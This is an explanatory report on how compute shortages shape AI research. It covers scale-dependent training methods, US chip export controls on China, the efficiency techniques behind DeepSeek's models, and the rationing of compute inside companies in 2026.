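Open-weight models make much of this work possible. Once a company has paid for pre-training and released the weights, anyone can download the model and experiment on it. A researcher can record what happens inside the network as it answers a question, switch off one component to see which ability disappears, or train the model further to see whether it develops an unwanted behavior. These experiments usually take a tiny fraction of the compute used for pre-training.

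The largest models are still difficult to run. DeepSeek's V4 Pro is free to download, but at one byte each, its 1.6 trillion parameters take up 1.6 terabytes, which alone would fill the memory of 20 H100s. The smaller Flash version, with 285 billion parameters, fits on one eight-chip machine. Whether a model fits on one machine matters in universities, because 41% of the researchers in the survey said their cluster could not run one job across several machines.

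Researchers can also pay to send questions to a model that runs on its developer's machines. This costs little and works even for frontier models whose parameters are secret. It is enough to test how a model behaves, but outsiders can't look inside the network, and the developer can change or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the experiment.

None of this helps much with questions about pre-training itself, such as whether different data would have produced a different model. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, an OpenAI model that links images with text. It took about three years for more careful experiments to show that CLIP's success depended less on how it compared matching and mismatched pairs than it first seemed. To answer such questions, researchers have to train several versions of a model that differ in only one respect. Training five versions of the one-billion-parameter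 Pythia model on four A100s would take three months, and training five versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model would take more than two years.

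## Do discoveries made in small experiments pay off without large clusters?

A method that halves the compute needed to train a small language model may reduce it by a much larger factor for a large model, or not at all. Researchers call a method scale-dependent if its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance, changes with the amount of compute used. The most important scale-dependent methods give larger gains at large scale, so a group with a few chips could invent one and benefit little from it.

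### Two error curves

In the scaling law L = E + a/Cᵇ, a/Cᵇ is the part of the loss that more compute can remove, and b sets how fast it falls as compute C grows. If an old and a new method have the same b, the new one saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. This may be true of the optimizer Muon compared with AdamW. In *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026), the fitted curves for both have a b of about 0.05. Muon's loss is only about 2% lower at any given compute, but loss falls so slowly as compute grows that AdamW needs 1.55 times as much compute to match it.

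If the new method has a larger b, its advantage grows as C increases. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a text one word at a time. They took E to be 1.9 and fitted a removable loss of 86.2/C^0.093 for the Transformer and 39.7/C^0.067 for the LSTM.

The compute needed to reach a removable loss R is (a/R)^(1/b). For R = 2.5, the Transformer needs (86.2/2.5)^(1/0.093), or about 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The LSTM needs (39.7/2.5)^(1/0.067), or about 8.4 × 10¹⁷, which is 25 times as much. The same calculation for other targets gives:

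| Removable loss | Transformer, FLOP | LSTM, FLOP | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1.25 × 10¹⁵ | 8.5 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 2.5 | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | 8.4 × 10¹⁷ | 25 |
| 1.5 | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 210 |
| 1.0 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²³ | 1,120 |

Gundlach and colleagues report gains of 7.9 and 29 for the first two targets. These differ slightly from the values in the table, probably because the published exponents are rounded. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4. But the largest Transformer in the study had only 29 million parameters and used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the last two rows are extrapolations.

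### Where a 22,000-fold gain came from

A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies that better methods made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the sources of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues put older components back into a 3.6-million-parameter Transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed.

Most components made little difference. The largest gain, a factor of 1.87, came from normalising the numbers inside the network before each layer instead of after it, which keeps them in a workable range. A newer way of marking word order gave 1.44. All the tested changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, gave 7.9, although multiplying their separate gains would predict 21.7. The team suspects that modern components work best together, so one old part does more damage in a modern network than it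 did in an old one. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text and mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each word, brings the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times too small.

Scale can account for much of the rest. The team extrapolated its curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which it takes as typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data contributes a factor of 3.7, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.6. Because these gains multiply, they are more fairly compared in doublings. The total gain of about 3,360 is 11.7 doublings, and 10.4 of these, or 88%, come from the Transformer and the better balance.

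Some mistakes show up only in large runs, such as a poor balance between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. For a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the 2020 rule implies a model with 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the Chinchilla formula implies 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, following the 2020 rule uses only 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰ FLOP but about 18 times as much at 10²⁴, so a laboratory that trained only small models would hardly have noticed the mistake.

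Scale dependence also makes progress look steadier than it is. Suppose laboratories invent nothing new and only train ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, with compute growing at its historical rate. Their methods would appear to improve by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

The figure of 3,360 is very uncertain because it comes from extrapolating the measured curves across a roughly 65,000-fold increase in compute. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Few people have worked out how to train large LSTMs well, so better settings might narrow the gap. Nobody knows how many developers followed the 2020 rule, either. The claim that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured gain is more robust, since it held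 when the team varied the difference between the exponents.

It may even be too cautious, because the team counted mixture-of-experts as a constant gain of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two other studies, one estimating a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ widely, but in both studies the gain grows with compute.

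Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, also found small gains from better model designs at small scale. They combined public model designs and public datasets from different years, trained each combination with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and compared the results on easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Between 2019 and 2025, better model designs gave a gain of 3.7 and better data gave a gain of 12. Patel and Han still think research on model design was useful, because much of it kept large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that hardly shows in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. They also suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to absorb poor text.

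### Methods that hurt small models

Some methods look useless or harmful when researchers first test them with little compute. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide methods into compute-independent ones, which help at any scale, and compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear only with a lot of compute. They class both the Transformer and mixture-of-experts as compute-dependent. From published results, they estimated a gain of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts, compared with at most 1.7 for the compute-independent methods they reviewed.

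They then trained GPT-2-style models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters with different methods. Two of the methods change attention, the step in which a Transformer compares each word with the words before it. Sparse attention skips some comparisons, and multi-query attention stores less information about earlier words. A gain below 1 means the method needed more compute than the plain model.

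| Method | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, with FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

The two attention methods did much less harm in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues had predicted, but neither actually helped. And the combined gain of the supposedly compute-independent methods fell by nearly half, which doesn't fit the label very well. With only two sizes, and with training stopped long before the models had finished improving, the experiment is weak evidence for a general rule. (One entry also looks wrong. The larger model with sparse attention reached a lower final loss than the plain model, which should mean a gain above 1.)

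Small experiments can also miss benefits that appear only after training. Multi-query attention is useful mainly because it speeds up the finished model. In its inventor's tests, it cut the time to generate one token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. A small group that looked only at training loss would have rejected the method, even though it makes large models much cheaper to serve.

### The optimizer that was supposed to fade

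For a while, Muon looked like an optimizer whose advantage disappears as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best alternatives, including Muon, were up to 1.4 times as efficient as AdamW on the smallest models but only about 1.1 times on the largest. From a curve fitted to the results, they predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) also reports that some simple optimizers beat AdamW in small models but not in larger ones.

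Wen and colleagues also found that many inventors who claimed to have doubled efficiency had compared their optimizer with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing only the learning rate in one widely copied recipe made AdamW itself up to twice as fast.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspected that settings also explained the shrinking advantage. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and its best value can depend on the network's width (the number of values each layer passes on). AdamW's learning rate should halve when the width doubles, but Muon's should stay the same for most layers. If a researcher enlarges a network from a width of 512 to 2,048 and applies AdamW's rule to Muon, the steps in those layers will be a quarter of the right size.

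Muon kept a gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters with the right rules, but its gain at 1.4 billion fell below 1.1 with rules that work for AdamW. This probably explains at least part of the disagreement. Wen and colleagues had tuned each optimizer separately on smaller models and predicted the best settings for the largest, but they fully checked that prediction only for AdamW.

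Muon has since matched or beaten AdamW in larger runs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found this in models with 30 and 72 billion parameters, of which 3 and 8 billion are active at a time, in runs of up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) tracks a calculation inside Muon in models from 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and predicts that the usual version of the calculation would become too inaccurate in some layers of a frontier model. DeepSeek used a more accurate version for V4. A discovery made for a few dollars therefore carried over to frontier models, but only after other people had paid for much larger experiments.

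### Predicting a large run from small ones

Nobody has enough compute to test every idea at full size. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has described how its researchers try many ideas at small scale, test the promising ones at medium scale, and move those that still work to larger experiments.

Researchers can fit a scaling law to a series of small models, called a scaling ladder. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a ladder to predict test scores in two steps, because the share of questions a model answers correctly doesn't follow a simple curve. They first predict the model's loss on a particular task from its size and amount of training data, then predict its score from that loss.

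The other tool is hyperparameter transfer. Hyperparameters are settings researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Researchers find the best values on a small model, where they can make dozens of attempts, then use formulas to adjust them for the large one, as Qiu and colleagues did. The formulas come from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks and can be inaccurate for real ones. Qiu and colleagues warn that researchers may need to correct them if width changes more than tenfold.

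Small experiments can predict the loss of a large run very accurately. In spring 2026 the Marin project published a predicted loss of 2.252 before launching a run of 10²³ FLOP, and the finished model's loss was slightly lower (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Test scores are harder to predict. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, 2026) reports predicting them for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those of the small experiments.

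Predicting how one familiar design will perform is easier than telling which of two designs is better. With a scaling exponent b of 0.05, a 2% error in the loss means an error of about 40% in compute, which is more than many new methods save. Stopping training early can also mislead researchers. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling* (2024) suggests that they can generally estimate a model's final loss after a third of its training, but Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times near the end. The optimizer that leads a third of the way through may therefore not finish with the lowest loss.

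Predictions also fail when the small models differ from the large one in an important way. The 2020 rule for balancing model size and data was based on small experiments, and it was wrong partly because its inventors left out parameters that make up a large share of a small model but a tiny share of a large one. Data filtering may be another example. Forethought cites a study that found that removing poor text helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best to filter nothing.

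Some training methods don't work at all below a certain size. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 attempts, but one that solves it once in 10,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of doing so. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning probably benefits strongly from scale, though nobody has measured this cleanly.

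Larger tests soon take up most of the budget. Suppose a laboratory tries 1,000 ideas with 10¹⁹ FLOP each, then the best 50 with 10²¹ each, and the best five with 10²³ each. At $2 per H100-hour and a third of peak speed, the first round costs about $17,000, the second $83,000 and the third $830,000. A university group could pay for the first round, but it wouldn't know which of its 50 best ideas work at scale.

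Researchers disagree about how much this hurts poorer laboratories. Tom Davidson has argued that people can extrapolate from small experiments, and points out that methods kept improving even as fewer laboratories could afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, replies that leading laboratories now call an experiment small if it uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That may be enough to reveal a scale-dependent gain, but few outsiders have that much hardware. Muon supports Davidson's view, while the 2020 rule supports Josephson's. The harm to a poorer laboratory probably depends on how large the gain already is at the scale it can afford.

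### Finding a method and benefiting from it

The Transformer is consistent with the idea that large gains need large clusters, even though its inventors developed it on eight chips. They only needed to see that it was better, not how large its full gain would be. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and the basic Transformer matched it with 3.3 × 10¹⁸. At current rental prices, the earlier system would cost $127 to train and the Transformer $5.50.

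The saving at that size was therefore about $120 per training run. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a Transformer run costs about $21,500. If the gain at that scale really is 352-fold, training an LSTM to perform as well would cost $7.6 million. The Transformer was therefore cheap to invent, but only people who could pay for much larger runs than the ones that led to it could save much money by using it.

Better balancing of model size and data, by contrast, took a lot of compute both to discover and to use. Barnett found that many important methods needed little hardware, but this is compatible with most of the measured gain appearing only at large scale.

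A poor laboratory can immediately benefit from a method that helps at every scale. But if it finds a method that helps more at large scale, most of the benefit goes to whoever has a large cluster, unless the laboratory can sell the idea, keep it secret until it finds a partner, or rent enough chips for one big run. Small developers have also gained less from other people's inventions. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer training with 10¹⁶ FLOP may have gained only a 20-fold improvement from better methods over about a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement they would expect from hardware.

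Small laboratories can still look for scale-dependent methods by measuring how a method's gain changes with the size of the run. Imagine a method that needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old one in a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP and 1.6 times as much in a run of 10¹⁸. It does worse in both tests, but if the trend continues, it breaks even at 10²⁰ FLOP and needs about a third as much compute as the old method at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight chips two generations older than the H100, so measuring such a trend needn't cost much. Extrapolating it over seven more factors of ten is much less certain, as the wide range around their own estimate shows. A small laboratory can use such trends to choose which ideas deserve a larger test, but the larger test still needs funding.

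Forethought calculated from an earlier version of the MIT figures that the field's efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even that slower progress came almost entirely from one invention, the Transformer. If compute stopped growing, existing methods would stop yielding larger gains, and researchers would find it harder to recognise new methods that help only in larger runs.

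Ideas that researchers find during a compute shortage could become more valuable later. A method whose benefit depends on scale might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 3 during the shortage, but by much more once larger clusters are available, even if its inventors never get to use one.

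## What happened when Chinese laboratories lost access to the best chips?

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Chinese laboratories still had electricity, and the largest had money, so this is the best real example of a shortage caused by denied access. The example is imperfect because the rules kept changing and many restricted chips seem to have reached China anyway.

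### Four years of changing rules

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia then designed the H800 for China. It matched the H100 at AI arithmetic, but its links to neighbouring chips carried 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

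The bureau stopped H800 sales with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The rule changed the performance limits and required exporters to report sales of some chips just below them, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia's next Chinese model, the H20, had about a seventh of the H100's speed but plenty of memory. In December 2024 the government also restricted the fast memory that Chinese companies need to build their own AI chips.

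The government then reversed itself several times. It blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again in July. A September rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies was in force for six weeks before being suspended for a year (Federal Register, 2025). Under the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, officials would consider each application to export chips such as the H200 to China instead of normally refusing, but sales of a chip to China could not exceed half of what its maker shipped to American customers.

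Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026 and then stopped, without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If the chips were all H200s at an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 of them, equivalent to about 5% of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025.

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other companies' foreign data centres without a licence. They needed one to import the chips into their own data centres abroad, a requirement that Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* dates to November 2023. On 19 November the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) began requiring data centres anywhere to have a licence to provide a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters in China. The rule exempts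 systems that recommend products or videos. It also requires licences for chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

The threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in TFLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000 at 16 bits, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. Running at a third of full speed for 90 days, that many chips would perform 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is enough for a great many experiments but less than a tenth of what training GPT-4o probably took.

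### Chips they could still get

Some laboratories had bought early. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s before the controls began.

Other laboratories rented Nvidia chips abroad. In August 2026 a US agency was reviewing how Chinese companies legally did this, after the release of the model Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Just before the November rule, Chinese companies were hurrying to reserve more foreign capacity, according to three unnamed people in a Reuters story (summarised in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports*).

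Smuggling may have supplied even more. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would equal 1.0 to 1.8 million H100s, depending on the chips' generation. Chinese companies' combined smuggled capacity would therefore have been about the same as OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

Their public evidence of smuggling is mostly trade statistics. China records 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records sending to China. This gap proves little by itself, because China counts where goods were made, Taiwan counts where it ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers. Prices are stronger evidence. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server costs. The full estimate rests on data that the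 company sells to subscribers, so outsiders can't check it. But black-market prices suggest that smuggling had not ended the shortage. A rack of Nvidia's newer B300 chips cost $2.8 million in November, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

China also makes its own AI chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at about four-fifths of an H100's speed, but Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced chip-making machines, and fast memory is scarce. Software is another obstacle. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's.

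The United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025 and China had 15%, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). The data cover only 10 to 20% of global capacity, and owners of smuggled chips have reason not to disclose them. The figures also count machines by location rather than by user, so a Chinese company renting computing capacity in Malaysia would not add to China's share.

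### How DeepSeek saved compute

DeepSeek trained V3, which it released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its technical report put the cost of the final run alone at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour. If that run took the same share of spending as final runs did at MiniMax, Z.ai or OpenAI, V3 cost $25 million to $58 million to develop.

Much of the saving came from sparse expert layers, also called mixture-of-experts. Each such layer in V3 contains 256 small networks, or experts, plus one that is always active. For every token, the model picks the eight experts it rates most relevant. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). Meta's Llama 3.1-405B,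 which uses all its parameters for every token, took about 11 times as much and did no better on most benchmarks. Sparsity doesn't explain all of the difference, since the two companies also used different data.

Sparse layers save arithmetic but not memory, because every expert has to stay loaded. DeepSeek saved memory in the attention step. A Transformer normally stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token to avoid recomputing them for every new one. With ordinary attention, a model of V3's shape would store 32,768 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. V3 instead stores a compressed summary of 576 numbers and reconstructs what it needs. For a text of 100,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, this reduces the storage from 400 gigabytes to 7. Most developers had already stopped using ordinary attention, however, and the saving is about 3.6-fold compared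 with a common design in which groups of attention heads share their keys and values. The method matters most for serving customers, because a chip with more free memory can handle more requests at once.

V3 also does most of its multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory the numbers take up and can double the speed of the arithmetic, but rounding errors may spoil the training. DeepSeek limited the errors by scaling small blocks of numbers separately, so that one very large value didn't wipe out the detail in all the others, and by adding up results at higher precision. In its tests, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

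The last group of methods deals with traffic between chips. The experts are on different machines, so the chips constantly send tokens to each other and wait for the results. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four machines and arranged the work so that chips could process one batch while exchanging data for another. It also reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on every H800, about 15%, to manage this traffic.

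DeepSeek's later models save compute on long texts. In V3.2, a small network scores the earlier tokens and selects 2,048 of them, and the main attention step uses only those. That is less than 2% of a 128,000-token text.

### Would DeepSeek have done this anyway?

Most of these ideas are older than the controls. Researchers at Google published the modern form of sparse expert layers in 2017, and by 2021 they had used them in a model with more than a trillion parameters. In 2019 one of those researchers, Noam Shazeer, proposed multi-query attention, which stores fewer keys and values. A team at IBM demonstrated 8-bit training in 2018, and Nvidia built 8-bit arithmetic into the H100, which it announced seven months before the first controls. DeepSeek built on this work by using many more, smaller experts, compressing the keys and values instead of discarding some, and making 8-bit training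 work in a very large run.

Companies with far more chips also used some of the same methods. Google said in February 2024, ten months before DeepSeek released V3, that Gemini 1.5 used sparse expert layers. Meta used both these layers and 8-bit training for Llama 4 in 2025, although it may have been following DeepSeek by then. Saving compute helps any developer, because a laboratory with ten times as many chips can use the same methods to train a better model.

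The communication methods are the most likely to have been a response to the controls, because slow links were the H800's one real handicap. The case is only partial, though, because the controls weakened the links between chips in the same machine, while the slower links between machines were as good as those an American customer could buy. The four-machine limit would therefore help on H100s too. Without the controls, DeepSeek would probably have built something similar but put less effort into the details.

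A shortage of money could have had the same effect. Z.ai had so little revenue that it could hardly have spent several billion dollars on compute even if it had been free to buy any chip. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

### Research before and after the controls

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, tried to measure the effect of American policy by comparing Chinese developers with American ones. They counted how often each group copied projects related to language models on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in the weeks around four policy events. Three were chip controls and the fourth was a 2022 law that subsidised American chip-making. Afterwards, copying rose by 0.143 a week per project among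 Chinese developers and by 0.012 among Americans. The difference was greatest around the chip controls.

Jin and colleagues used a weak method to tell the two groups apart. They classed any copy made before 6 p.m. as Chinese and any later one as American. GitHub's public records use Greenwich time, and if the study did too, its "Chinese" group includes the entire European working day and the American morning. One event is also hard to interpret because DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the controls of December 2024, and developers may have been copying projects in response to that remarkable model. Copying existing code is also very different from discovering a new method.

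The same study found that after October 2022, the number of Chinese papers on saving compute and memory rose relative to the number of American ones. But it compared numbers of papers, not shares of each country's output. Suppose both countries publish 1,000 AI papers, 100 of them on efficiency. If China then doubles its output to 2,000 papers, 200 of them on efficiency, the study's measure rises by 100, even though efficiency still accounts for 10% of Chinese papers. China's output was growing fast, and it now publishes more AI papers than any other country. The evidence is consistent with a shift towards efficiency, but it doesn't establish one.

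No study has compared Chinese laboratories that lost access to the best chips with similar laboratories that kept it. This would be hard to do because the controls applied to the whole country at once, and laboratories that got around them don't say so.

### The gap with American models

Chinese models have followed American ones fairly closely. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that they had been an average of seven months behind since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. According to a newer estimate in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, slightly more than in October 2025. The average difference in scores is about the same as that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

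The gap in compute is much larger. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. It also estimates that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Its guess for OpenAI's o1, which R1 was meant to match, is ten times as much.

A rough calculation converts the compute gap into a delay. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make compute ten times as effective each year, effective compute grows 50-fold a year, and the follower reaches each level of it about seven months after the leader. If methods make compute only three times as effective each year, the delay is about ten months. A four-month delay would correspond to a gap in effective compute of only 2.5 to 3.7 times.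 If the benchmarks measure both sides fairly, the followers therefore seem to have made up a factor of roughly three or four in some other way.

Epoch AI considers several possible sources for it. Epoch AI doubts that followers invent better methods than the leaders do, because finding new methods takes experiments and the leaders can run more of them. Copying published methods helps followers, but the leaders can copy too, especially from a company as open as DeepSeek.

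It rates learning from rivals' models as the most convincing explanation. A laboratory that is behind collects many answers from a stronger model and trains its own model on them, a practice loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (the developer of Kimi) and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. In DeepSeek's own experiments, a model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%. About 4 billion tokens of such answers can be enough, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude.

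Distillation has limits. The smallest model in the same experiment, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on an easier mathematics test but only 33.8% on difficult science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. Distilled models may therefore look better on popular benchmarks than they are in general use. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold compute gap "several times" but doesn't close it, which fits the rough calculation above.

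### Did the shortage help or hurt?

Liang estimated in 2024 that Chinese laboratories needed about four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed half of the gap to weaker model design and training and half to weaker data. His estimate contradicts the optimistic view that scarcity made Chinese laboratories use compute more efficiently than their rivals. V3 came out a few months later and changed many people's minds, but scarcity can't explain all of its efficiency, because the chips were nearly as fast as H100s and most of the ideas were older.

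Chinese laboratory leaders have mostly complained about the shortage. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that OpenAI could put enormous amounts of compute into next-generation research, while his team used most of its own just to meet delivery commitments. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less. Tang Jie of Z.ai said the gap might be widening. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 attributed the model's narrower world knowledge to less training compute. These people have an interest in cheaper access to chips, but a laboratory facing a shortage would be expected to serve customers first and cut experiments, which fits Lin's description.

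The claim that Chinese laboratories would be leading without the controls is too strong. They were already behind before October 2022, when they could still buy any chip they could afford. Talent is part of the reason. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Smaller companies such as Z.ai also lacked money. With unlimited access to chips, China's largest technology companies could probably have narrowed the gap, but it is much harder to show that they would have closed it.

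Although the gap stayed steady, the controls might have kept Chinese laboratories from catching up, while distillation and rented chips kept them from falling further behind. The controls also had little effect at first, because DeepSeek trained its most famous model on chips that were legal when they went on sale, and a laboratory can use a chip for years after a ban.

The November 2026 rule will test Chinese laboratories harder because it targets rented capacity, which they can lose almost at once. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and some data-centre owners with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, according to Nanos and colleagues. They also point out that a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre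 in the United States and use it from abroad. If the rule cuts off much of the rented supply, experiments would probably suffer first, and the effect on new models might not appear until late 2027.

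## Which research approaches suffer most when large clusters are scarce?

American laboratories could buy any chip on the market in 2026, but they also ran short because customers wanted more computing power than chip makers and data-centre builders could supply. Managers had to decide which research would get the remaining chips.

### The shortage of 2026

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) compared how much text the world's chips could produce with how much people wanted. It modelled Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which provided roughly 40% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These chips could generate about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests. A coding agent typically sends much longer requests, with around 25,000 tokens of input, and the chips have to reread the stored input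 for every token they generate. That lowers the total to 6 billion a second.

Epoch AI based its estimate of demand on heavy users. Meta's employees each used about 1 million output tokens a day, and Apple reportedly gives some engineers a budget for up to 25 million a day. If all of the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second.

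The world's capacity to serve a model of fixed size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while token use grows about tenfold. At those rates, demand from coding agents would exceed supply in about five months on the high estimate and three years on the low one. The date is very uncertain because nobody outside the companies knows how much of the growth comes from small models, which need far less compute per token.

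Rental prices are firmer evidence of a shortage. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 an index of actual deals stood at $2.74 and the median advertised price was $3.53. On 4 December, Faisal summarised brokers' accounts that prices for multi-year rentals were falling. But EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that H100 prices rose in the week to 28 November, so it is unclear whether the shortage was ending.

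### Rationing inside companies

Google designs its own AI chips but still could not meet its researchers' demand for computing. Its cloud division had signed contracts for more than $460 billion of future work, and its chip customers include Anthropic, a direct rival. Bloomberg's *Google's Own AI Researchers Jockey for Access to Its Computing* (2026, reprinted in The Star) describes how the shortage affected research.

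Andrew Dai, a former Google researcher, told Bloomberg that people who want more compute now often choose short-term questions whose answers might go into the next version of Gemini. In 2024 Google paused some research projects for about three months because of a large training run, and some people abandoned their work. In 2025 Dai noticed that Gemini could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that he would never get enough compute at Google to work on the problem, and left to found Elorian. Ioannis Antonoglou, who thought Google was giving post-training too little compute, had left the year before to co-found ReflectionAI.

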